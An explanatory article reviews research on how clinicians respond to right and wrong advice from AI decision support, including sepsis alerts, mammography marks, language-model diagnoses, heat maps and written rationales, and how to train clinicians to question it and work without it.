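# Training clinicians to handle disagreement with AI decision support and to work without it

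## What is AI decision support, and what do clinicians need to learn about it?

AI decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient but leaves the decision to the clinician. The advice may be an alert, a risk score, a mark on a medical image or a written recommendation. Doctors, nurses and other health professionals use it to notice illness sooner, find abnormalities they might miss, and look up conditions they rarely see. Some of the advice is wrong. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer, in which the software produces a first answer and the clinician, as the "final filter", accepts, rejects or revises it. Medical schools have long taught students to reach a diagnosis, but judging one that software has produced is a different skill, and most practicing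 clinicians trained before it was needed.

Software that writes up a consultation or codes a bill falls outside the definition because it gives no advice about what is wrong with the patient. Autonomous systems also fall outside it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. No specialist reads the images, so there is no clinician's judgement for the result to conflict with.

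These boundaries matter for reading the figures on use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians reported at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024, but only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. That lower figure probably understates decision support, because 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and a doctor may well ask for such a summary with one patient in mind. Records of what clinicians actually type point the same way. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed queries to OpenEvidence, a language-model service that answers clinical questions. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, it had 703,265 active US users in June 2026, against 355 in January 2024, and 51.9% of queries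 concerned clinical decisions. Three of the study's authors work for the company, a connection reported in TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*

### Three systems at work

When a nurse in an emergency department opens a patient's chart, a warning may appear that the patient is at risk of severe sepsis, a runaway response to infection that damages organs and is best treated early. The warning lists the measurements that contributed most to the risk score. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes this system at two emergency departments in San Diego. Once an hour, a neural network called COMPOSER uses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines to compute the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the score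 passes a threshold, the warning appears when the nurse opens the chart. She can reply that she suspects no infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that she will notify a doctor immediately. She can also close the chart without replying.

The listed measurements are an explanation, which here means anything a system shows to justify its advice. The alert appears without the nurse requesting it, and may come before she has thought of sepsis or an hour after she considered it and ruled it out. In some hospitals, the alert also involves other staff. In the children's emergency departments described in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), the nurse's alert prompts staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a short team discussion of the patient.

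Programs that mark images give advice while the clinician is still searching. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist draws a camera slowly back through the patient's bowel, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The program draws a coloured box on the video around a small patch of the lining, and she looks again and decides whether it is an adenoma or a fold with a bubble on it. This happens many times in one examination. The program is meant to raise her adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which an endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, which is a standard measure of an endoscopist's quality. As Sánchez points out, a mark directs attention to a place without offering a conclusion, and the clinician can check it easily by inspecting the spot. The absence of a mark is harder to check, because a missed adenoma could be anywhere in the bowel.

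In the third scene, a family doctor has seen a woman of 58 with three weeks of fever, some weight loss and a new heart murmur. He types this into a language model and asks what it could be. Within seconds it lists possible diagnoses, with a reason for each and tests to order. OpenEvidence composes its answers from a curated collection of medical sources and cites them, as the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* describes. Under the company's terms, quoted in Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026), the service is not meant as a diagnostic platform or a substitute for professional judgement. Doctors still ask it about diagnoses, which made up 13.9% of the queries in the Harvard study.

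With this kind of tool, doctors choose when to ask: before they have formed a view, partway through their thinking, or afterwards as a second opinion. The tool gives a conclusion in fluent prose, and Sánchez argues that checking that conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it alone. Citations help doctors check the facts, but are less help in judging whether those facts fit the patient. Doctors also tend to ask about what they know least. TechTarget reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries to OpenEvidence concerned non-surgical topics, where a surgeon is presumably less likely to spot a mistake.

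The hospital or department partly decides when clinicians see the AI's advice. A radiology department can show the AI's marks on a mammogram as soon as the image opens, or hold them back until the radiologist has recorded a finding. Holding them back is an example of commit-first reading, in which the clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. This takes more time, but it keeps a record of what the clinician would have decided alone, which would otherwise be lost.

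### How often the advice is right

Two numbers usually describe the accuracy of an alert or a mark. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, so a system with low sensitivity misses patients. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system leaves unflagged, and low specificity leads to false alarms.

Sensitivity and specificity don't measure what a nurse most wants to know about an alert, which is how likely it is to be right. Statisticians call the share of alerts that are right the positive predictive value. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had deployed, that found a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. If 66 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis, close to the proportion in that evaluation, the model flags 22 of them and misses 44. It also flags 17% of the 934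 patients without sepsis, about 159 people. Only 22 of the 181 alerts, or 12%, are therefore right. When few patients have a condition, even a modest rate of false alarms can produce far more false alerts than true ones.

Hospitals can adjust the alert threshold, and a lower one catches more sepsis but raises more false alarms. Boussina and colleagues set theirs to reach a sensitivity of 80%. In earlier work, about one in five alerts was correct at that sensitivity (a positive predictive value of 20.1%). Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. At those rates, a nurse would see a correct alert about once every three months, which would give her little experience from which to learn when to believe an alert.

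All these numbers are averages, and a system can do much worse on patients unlike those in its training data. COMPOSER partly addresses this by labelling unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of scoring them. A language model's answer to an open question has no single sensitivity or specificity, because the answer lists possibilities with reasons, and some parts can be right while others are wrong.

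### Four possible cases

Suppose the clinician has formed a judgement and the AI has produced advice. Each can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | AI advice is right | AI advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician's own judgement is right** | They agree, and the decision is correct. | The clinician should keep to the original judgement. The danger is automation bias. |
| **Clinician's own judgement is wrong** | The clinician should change course. The danger is under-reliance. | Neither has the correct answer. If they agree, nothing warns the clinician. |

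Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, so that its errors become the user's errors. AHRQ links it particularly to time pressure and heavy workload, the conditions in which hospitals most want the help. It includes errors of omission, as when an endoscopist looks less carefully because the system has not marked anything on the screen. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, rejecting or ignoring correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Experiments have documented both automation bias and under-reliance among clinicians, including experienced ones.

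An override is a clinician's decision to act against the system's advice, whether or not that decision was good. Overrides protect the patient in the upper right cell and harm the patient in the lower left, so readers can learn little from a count of overrides alone. If only one sepsis alert in five is right, nurses who check every patient and then dismiss four alerts in five may be doing what they should.

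Training has to improve decisions both in cases where only the clinician is right and in cases where only the AI is right, and it has to do so at the same time. For example, suppose that, in 1,000 cases, a clinician working alone would be right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, with independent errors. Both would be right in 720 cases and both wrong in 20. Only the clinician would be right in 80 cases, and only the AI in 180.

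Before training, the clinician accepts most advice. She overrides the AI in 20 of the 80 cases where she should and follows it in 170 of the 180 where she should, so she decides correctly in 720 + 20 + 170 = 910 cases. A course then teaches her to be suspicious. She now overrides the AI in 76 of the 80 cases where it is wrong, but follows it in only 100 of the 180 where it would have corrected her, so her total falls to 720 + 76 + 100 = 896. Her score on a test made up only of AI errors would rise from 25% to 95%, even though her patients would be slightly worse off than before. They would also be worse off than if she had always followed the AI, which was right in 900 cases.

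The example keeps the other two cells unchanged, but real training may change them. When the clinician and the AI are both right, a clinician who has learned to doubt everything can abandon the correct answer, or spend time confirming it that another patient needed. When both give the same wrong answer, the clinician can catch the error only if she routinely checks answers against the patient, whatever the screen shows.

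The table simplifies practice in several ways. It gives all errors equal weight, though missing a case of sepsis usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary blood test. It classes advice as right or wrong, but a 20% risk estimate is not wrong just because the patient stays well. Its rows apply only if the clinician had formed a judgement before the advice came, and a nurse surprised by an alert may not have done so. Most importantly, the clinician does not know at the time which column applies.

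For that reason, Sánchez describes good reliance by how the clinician works, not by how the case turns out. A clinician with what he calls "calibrated" reliance thinks of possible diagnoses before looking at the AI's answer, weighs that answer alongside everything else she knows about the patient, and checks further when it conflicts with her own view. A clinician with "uncalibrated" reliance lets the AI's answer direct her thinking and defers to it when they conflict. He presents these as two ends of a continuum and says the framework still needs testing. The distinction is useful for teaching because an instructor can observe whether a student checked further after a disagreement long before anyone knows who was right.

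### What clinicians need to be able to do

Besides affecting single decisions, working with AI for months or years may change what a clinician can do alone. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) distinguishes three ways this could happen. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a clinician once had. Never-skilling is the failure to build a skill because AI did the work during training. Mis-skilling is learning an AI system's errors as if they were correct practice.

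Evidence on how often any of these occurs is still accumulating, but physicians already worry, more about the next generation than about themselves. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70% were very or somewhat concerned about loss of skills among current students and residents, and 28% about their own. Trainees are heavy users, with residents and fellows submitting 27.2% of physicians' queries to OpenEvidence.

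Formal training in AI has lagged behind its use. In the same survey, 27% of physicians had received no training in AI from any source, and of those who had received some, only 11% described it as "a lot". These figures don't measure what the courses taught. A course could explain how neural networks work without making a doctor better at handling the cases in the two difficult cells of the table.

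Clinicians first need to be able to question AI advice, which means noticing that it may be wrong for this patient and knowing what to check. Serious errors may be too rare in ordinary work to practise on, so teachers and researchers sometimes deliberately put mistakes, called planted errors, into the advice. Checking often leaves a disagreement unresolved, and clinicians need a separate ability to settle it. For example, a nurse may not suspect an infection when an alert shows high risk. The next hour of treatment cannot follow both her assessment and the alert, and she may have a few minutes to decide whom to call.

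Clinicians also need to be able to work without the system. Unaided performance, meaning how well a clinician does a task with the AI switched off, matters most in downtime, when a clinical computer system cannot be used. It also matters, less obviously, during a silent failure, when the system still runs and looks normal but its advice has become unreliable. Everyone on the ward knows when downtime has stopped the alerts, but the alerts keep coming during a silent failure, and staff who can still recognise sepsis themselves have a better chance of noticing that the alerts no longer match the patients.

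## How do clinicians respond to wrong and right advice?

Researchers mostly study how clinicians respond to AI advice through experiments that use cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports one that later studies often cite. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a grade that they believed came from an AI system, but the system was not real. The first 10 suggested grades were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

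When the suggested grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 19.8% right, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most influenced by suggested grades that were too high.

These figures compare how radiologists read with wrong advice and with right advice. The researchers did not measure how the radiologists read without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so some of the gap may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones.

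### What the eyes do when the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026), an eye-tracking study, compared the same readers' performance with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with marks from a commercial program. Forty of the mammograms showed cancer, and the program had missed 14 of those. On these 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six).

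Another 14 mammograms showed no cancer, but the program had marked something on them anyway. The readers' median specificity on these rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Readers who simply followed the marks would have done worse. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the program placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it when reading alone, but only two did so with AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

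Both results could also be explained by the order of the readings. Everyone read without AI first, so if the readers had become less willing to flag anything by the second round, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity would have risen. The gaze data are some evidence against this. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as saying that the readers' visual search changed only when the AI was wrong.

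The cameras recorded fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. On cancers that the program had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, against 0.47 when reading alone. On normal images with false marks, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds, against 0.56. Taib and colleagues interpret the lower fixation rate as a sign of reduced search effort. If they are right, part of the error happens before any decision, because a reader who searches less thoroughly may never see a suspicious patch, rather than seeing it and deferring to the AI.

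That is probably not the whole mechanism, because the fixation rate dropped by only about 6% while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may well have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark.

AI can also help radiologists look in the right places. Hall (2025) describes an earlier study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a different AI program. With AI, they looked longer at regions with lesions. A combined measure of how well they separated cancers from normal images rose by 4%, but sensitivity, specificity and reading time stayed the same.

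### Novices and experts

Later research has mostly supported the pattern by experience in Dratsch's results, with complications. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) used the real mistakes of a working model. Eight pathologists examined 115 slides of larynx tissue with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The AI helped overall, raising the pathologists' sensitivity for invasive cancer from 82.7% to 88.8%.

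In 19 of 312 AI-assisted readings of cancer slides, both the model and the pathologist missed the cancer. All 19 involved the same six slides, and the model had displayed a low confidence score on each. In five of these readings, the pathologist had recognised the cancer when working alone. Specialists in head and neck disease tended to diagnose a serious precancerous change, even when the AI suggested something milder. A recently qualified pathologist and a non-specialist accepted answers that were much further off, such as normal tissue. They had received a written guide and a video tutorial on the system, but seem to have ignored the confidence score. With so few people, this is closer to a set of case histories than a measurement, but it shows clinicians following a model's own errors rather than ones planted by researchers.

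Radiographers, who take X-rays and often give a first opinion on them, show a similar difference. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers on 21 X-ray examinations of the arm and hand. Their AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21.

| Change in accuracy after seeing the AI's advice | Students | Qualified radiographers |
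|---|---|---|
| AI right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| AI wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |

The students said they changed their minds after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses, compared with 19.3% for the radiographers. Switching more often did not help the students when the AI was right, and they lost more accuracy than the radiographers when it was wrong. These figures are rough because each person saw only three examinations and 40 of the 94 participants used a mobile phone. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was also not statistically significant.

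The sharpest contrast comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 radiology residents read descriptions of fictional breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Those in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, chose correctly almost as often with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with right ones (90.7%).

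The task is a likely reason why these advanced residents held firm when Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did not. The residents had a written description that already stated what the image showed, and the false estimates were far off, differing from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points. A radiologist looking at a mammogram has to decide what a faint shadow is, and a suggested grade can influence that decision. Expertise seems to protect clinicians best where they can be sure of their own reading, and the eye-tracking study suggests that it protects them poorly when the AI fails to mark an abnormality. General instruction about AI does not guarantee protection either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had all completed a course in AI literacy.

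AI can also change how confident clinicians are in an answer without changing the answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms alone and then with AI. When residents kept the same grade but became more or less confident in it, the reason was usually greater trust in the AI rather than a new finding in the image. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, who cite the study, report that this was the reason in 83.4% of such cases. If the AI and a resident make the same mistake, this reassurance makes the resident less likely to look again.

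Two studies suggest that clinicians are no more easily misled by AI than by other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second of two readers saw a first opinion from either a colleague or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

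### How far the experiments stand for practice

By planting errors, researchers can compare many clinicians on the same mistake, but to get enough mistakes they have to make the AI far worse than one a hospital would normally buy. Dratsch's system was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, and half of the risk estimates in Dusunceli Atman's study were false. Taib and colleagues planted no errors but chose their cases so that the program was wrong on 28 of 60. Two-thirds of their mammograms showed cancer, whereas ordinary screening finds roughly five or six cancers per thousand women.

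A high error rate inflates the total harm because participants see bad advice so often. Its effect on how they respond to each error is less clear. People grow wary of an AI after catching several mistakes. In Rainey's study, average trust fell from about 4 to a little over 3 on a five-point scale after only three examinations. Users of a system that is almost always right get no such warning, so they might follow its rare errors more readily than the experiments suggest. Rare targets could make this worse. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a paper on visual search, accurate computer aids reduce the tendency to miss rare targets, while inaccurate aids lead people to miss more cancers.

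Other differences have the opposite effect. No patient depended on the answers in these experiments, and participants usually had less information than at work and no colleague to ask. But few of them had patients waiting, and time pressure could make checking worse.

Large trials in ordinary care can show whether AI does more good than harm overall, but not how clinicians responded to each piece of advice. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. A large rise in missed cases would have led to more cancers surfacing between screening rounds, but these were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). Radiologists may still have followed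 some wrong AI advice, but the additional cancers they found outnumbered any they missed as a result.

Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after the eye-tracking results, *Radiology* published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. The findings are compatible because the eye-tracking results concern only cancers that the AI missed, while the later study averages over everything the AI flagged.

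### Rejecting correct advice

In 15 readings in Bellahsen-Harrar's study, the model correctly identified an invasive cancer, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist recorded a precancerous change. That is three times the number of readings in which pathologists recognised a cancer alone but missed it with AI. Yet the paper's title and conclusions emphasise over-reliance, as does much of the research. Under-reliance is less dramatic, because a clinician who rejects good advice makes a mistake she could have made without the AI.

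The largest body of evidence comes from drug alerts. When a doctor prescribes two medicines that may interact, the prescribing software interrupts with a warning. Most of these alerts use fixed rules, not machine learning, but they give advice about a particular patient and leave the decision to the doctor. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies and found that clinicians override 79.8% of such alerts, with rates in single studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%.

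The share of those overrides judged to be mistakes ranged from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, a range so wide that it must partly reflect different alerts and different standards of judgement. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. As with the sepsis alerts, many of the overrides may have been sensible, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms turn overriding into a habit, until clinicians overlook an alert that would have prevented harm.

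Clinicians override more selective alerts less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers that appeared only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), and 845 of those overrides were for patients who had taken such a drug before. For the other patients, they overrode only 37 of 949 alerts, about 4%. They seem to have weighed the warning against something they knew about the patient, as they should, although having taken a drug before does not prove that it is safe to continue.

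Clinicians' responses also depend on how an alert interrupts them. At the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders stopped 1%. Mandatory alerts presumably left prescribers little choice, so the 96.9% reflects the software's design more than prescribers' trust in it.

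When doctors under-rely on a language model, they perform worse with its help than the model does alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their normal reference sources, and half had only the reference sources. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

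Sánchez lists the explanations that Goh and colleagues offered: poor prompting, attachment to a first idea, and dismissal of correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of them. Only the last two are under-reliance, since a doctor who prompts the AI poorly may never receive helpful advice.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a newer randomised trial with 70 clinicians, had more encouraging results. The AI and the clinician each assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Working with the AI therefore closed about half to two-thirds of the gap between clinicians using traditional resources and the AI alone, whereas Goh's physicians closed roughly a tenth of the equivalent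 gap.

People who know little about a disease may gain the most from AI advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students gave the right diagnosis in 77.5% of answers with a language model and 32.4% without one. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior doctors. Part of that rise could come from considering each case twice, because no group did so without AI. But access to a model does not always help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's standard answer to radiology cases did 5 points better than those without it, with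 a margin of error from 2 points worse to 12 points better. The form of the explanation made a considerable difference.

Across fields, the average lies between these results. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of studies, but on average they did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

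### Putting both kinds of error together

An invented example shows how the two failures combine. Suppose a clinician is right in 80% of cases without AI. With AI, she is right in 90% of the cases where its advice is right and 45% of those where it is wrong. If the AI is right nine times in ten, her overall accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5%. The AI improves her overall accuracy even though her accuracy falls from 80% to 45% in the cases where its advice is wrong.

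The benefit disappears if the share of cases in which the AI is right, *p*, falls to about 78%. This is the break-even point, where 90*p* + 45(1 − *p*) = 80, so *p* = 35/45.

| AI is right in | Clinician with AI is right in | Change from 80% unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of cases | 87.75% | +7.75 points |
| 90% | 85.5% | +5.5 points |
| 78% | about 80% | none |
| 70% | 76.5% | −3.5 points |
| 50% | 67.5% | −12.5 points |

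The last two rows correspond to the error rates in Dratsch's and Dusunceli Atman's experiments. A clinician who always responded to advice in the same way would seem to be harmed by AI in those experiments but helped by it in a clinic where the AI is right nine times in ten.

In 1,000 cases at that clinic, the clinician would make 145 mistakes with AI and 200 without it. The AI is also wrong in 55 of the 145, but in the other 90 it gives the right answer and she does not use it. Most of her mistakes with AI are failures to use good advice, even though her error rate is much higher when the advice is wrong. Because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice here, losing one percentage point of accuracy when the advice is right cancels out a gain of nine points when it is wrong.

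The 45% will probably fall as the AI improves, because people check a reliable system less. Suppose a new version is right in 95% of cases, and the clinician, now more trusting, is right in only 20% of the cases it gets wrong. Her overall accuracy is 86.5%, just one point better than with the old version. The break-even point has risen from 78% to about 86%, so she is less protected if the AI's performance drops.

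## Can clinicians understand why a system gave its advice?

To avoid both kinds of error, a clinician has to tell good advice from bad, and the explanation on the screen seems likely to help. For example, if a sepsis alert lists a fast heart rate as its main reason, a nurse who knows that the patient has just walked back from the bathroom can discount it. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of their models transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

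Understanding a system can mean knowing why it gave this output for this patient, or knowing how it behaves in general: what it is for, what information it uses, whose records its developers trained it on, where the hospital set the alert threshold, and in which cases it tends to fail. Doctors know most drugs in this general way. They can say what dose to give, whom the drug harms and how often it works, even if they can't say why it failed in one patient.

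On-screen explanations concern the individual patient. Training takes place before that patient arrives, so it mostly has to teach how the system behaves in general, but it can also teach clinicians how to read an explanation and how much to trust it.

### Where explanations come from

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Aktas and colleagues, 2026) describes most AI models used in radiology as black boxes. A neural network turns an image into a score through millions of small calculations, almost none of which mean anything to a doctor. Explaining the score therefore takes an extra step that reduces these calculations to something a person can read, and every way of doing this loses some information.

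A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the score. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses a set of coarse grids from a late stage of the network, which record how strongly various learned patterns appear in each part of the image. The software calculates how much the score for pneumonia, for example, would change if the values in each grid rose slightly. It weights the grids accordingly, adds them together, discards negative values and stretches the result over the X-ray as colour. The grid may be only seven cells by seven, so one patch of colour can cover a large part of a lung. The map shows where the influence came from but not what the network detected there, which might be an infection, fluid or the edge of a medical device. A doctor who sees colour over a suspicious shadow is likely to supply her own explanation for it.

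Lists of factors often rely on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the things that contributed to it. For example, a model might give an average patient a 5% risk of sepsis. For a particular patient, it might give 15% based only on her high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness), 10% based only on her fast heart rate, and 30% based on both. Lactate adds 10 points if it is considered first and 20 if it is considered second, so its share is the average, 15. Heart rate adds 5 or 15, so its share is 10. The two shares add up to the full rise of 25 points.

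The arithmetic is exact, but the list doesn't show that the two findings raise the risk much more together than separately, or whether the model's use of a factor makes medical sense. If the inputs include a doctor's order for antibiotics, that order may top the list, and the nurse then learns only that a colleague already suspected an infection. Lists are more useful for catching bad data. For example, if a temperature of 24°C tops the list, someone probably mistyped it.

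Of the kinds of explanation a system can give, a written rationale looks the most human but is the least closely connected to the calculation behind the advice. A language model writes its rationale as it writes everything else, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. If it states the diagnosis first, the rationale that follows cannot have produced that diagnosis. If it reasons step by step before answering, the steps influence the answer but can still leave out whatever mattered most. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasons behind the model's output, which a well-written rationale may not do. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) treats faithfulness as essential in medicine.

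A model's rationale can read well even when its diagnosis is wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, point out that a model bases its rationale on the same reading of the case that led to its answer, so if it has misread the case, the rationale will fit the misreading. In their example, a sentence explaining that a raised segment on a heart tracing indicates a heart attack sounds just as authoritative if the patient really has pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart that can produce a similar tracing. An unsure colleague would probably hesitate, and a listener could take that as a sign of doubt.

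### Tests of heat maps and marks

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They were given short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had trained to be biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

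| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | No heat map | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered about two points of the loss, with a margin of error from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may have helped modestly, but they clearly did not make up for the loss.

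This result is important because the heat maps worked as intended. Malcom and Smith report that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. A clinician who saw colour over the bones, and knew that bones have nothing to do with pneumonia, had good evidence that the model was unsound. The trial doesn't show whether the participants overlooked the colour or saw it but didn't conclude that the model was unsound. Training could help with either problem, but a course that only explained what a heat map is would probably not be enough.

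Marks on an image can also make people accept advice faster. In a 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly justified the advice, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians reached the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, these rates fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, and the experiment had too few such cases to tell whether the groups differed.

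The physicians who saw boxes spent about four seconds less on the advice and agreed with it more readily, whether it was right or wrong. Yet they rated the advice no more useful and felt no more confident than the other group, so they may not have noticed how the boxes affected them. Because every physician saw one of the two types of explanation, the experiment cannot show whether either is better than no explanation.

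Adding a heat map to an AI's advice may change little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The second increase was small enough to be due to chance.

Pesapane's own experiment, published in *European Radiology* in 2026, gives a much more favourable result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heat maps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. When radiologists saw an altered grade before making their own decision, they followed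 it in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them. When they saw it after a first reading, they wrongly revised that reading in 33.9% of cases without heat maps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced radiologists improved most with heat maps, following 20.0% of altered grades instead of 41.7% when the AI's grade came first.

Halving the rate of such errors would be a large benefit, but the heat maps may not explain the whole reduction. The radiologists used them in the last round of readings, when they had already seen each mammogram twice. The errors may also have been easier to spot because the researchers created them by altering the grade. If the heat map still came from the unaltered calculation, a radiologist might have noticed that the two did not match. When a model makes its own mistake, the grade and the heat map come from the same faulty calculation and are more likely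 to agree.

### Tests of written rationales

Khanna and colleagues tested the effect of a rationale by giving 257 medical students the same kind of advice with or without one. The students chose among five drugs for each of 15 patients, before and after seeing a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time. A rationale raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

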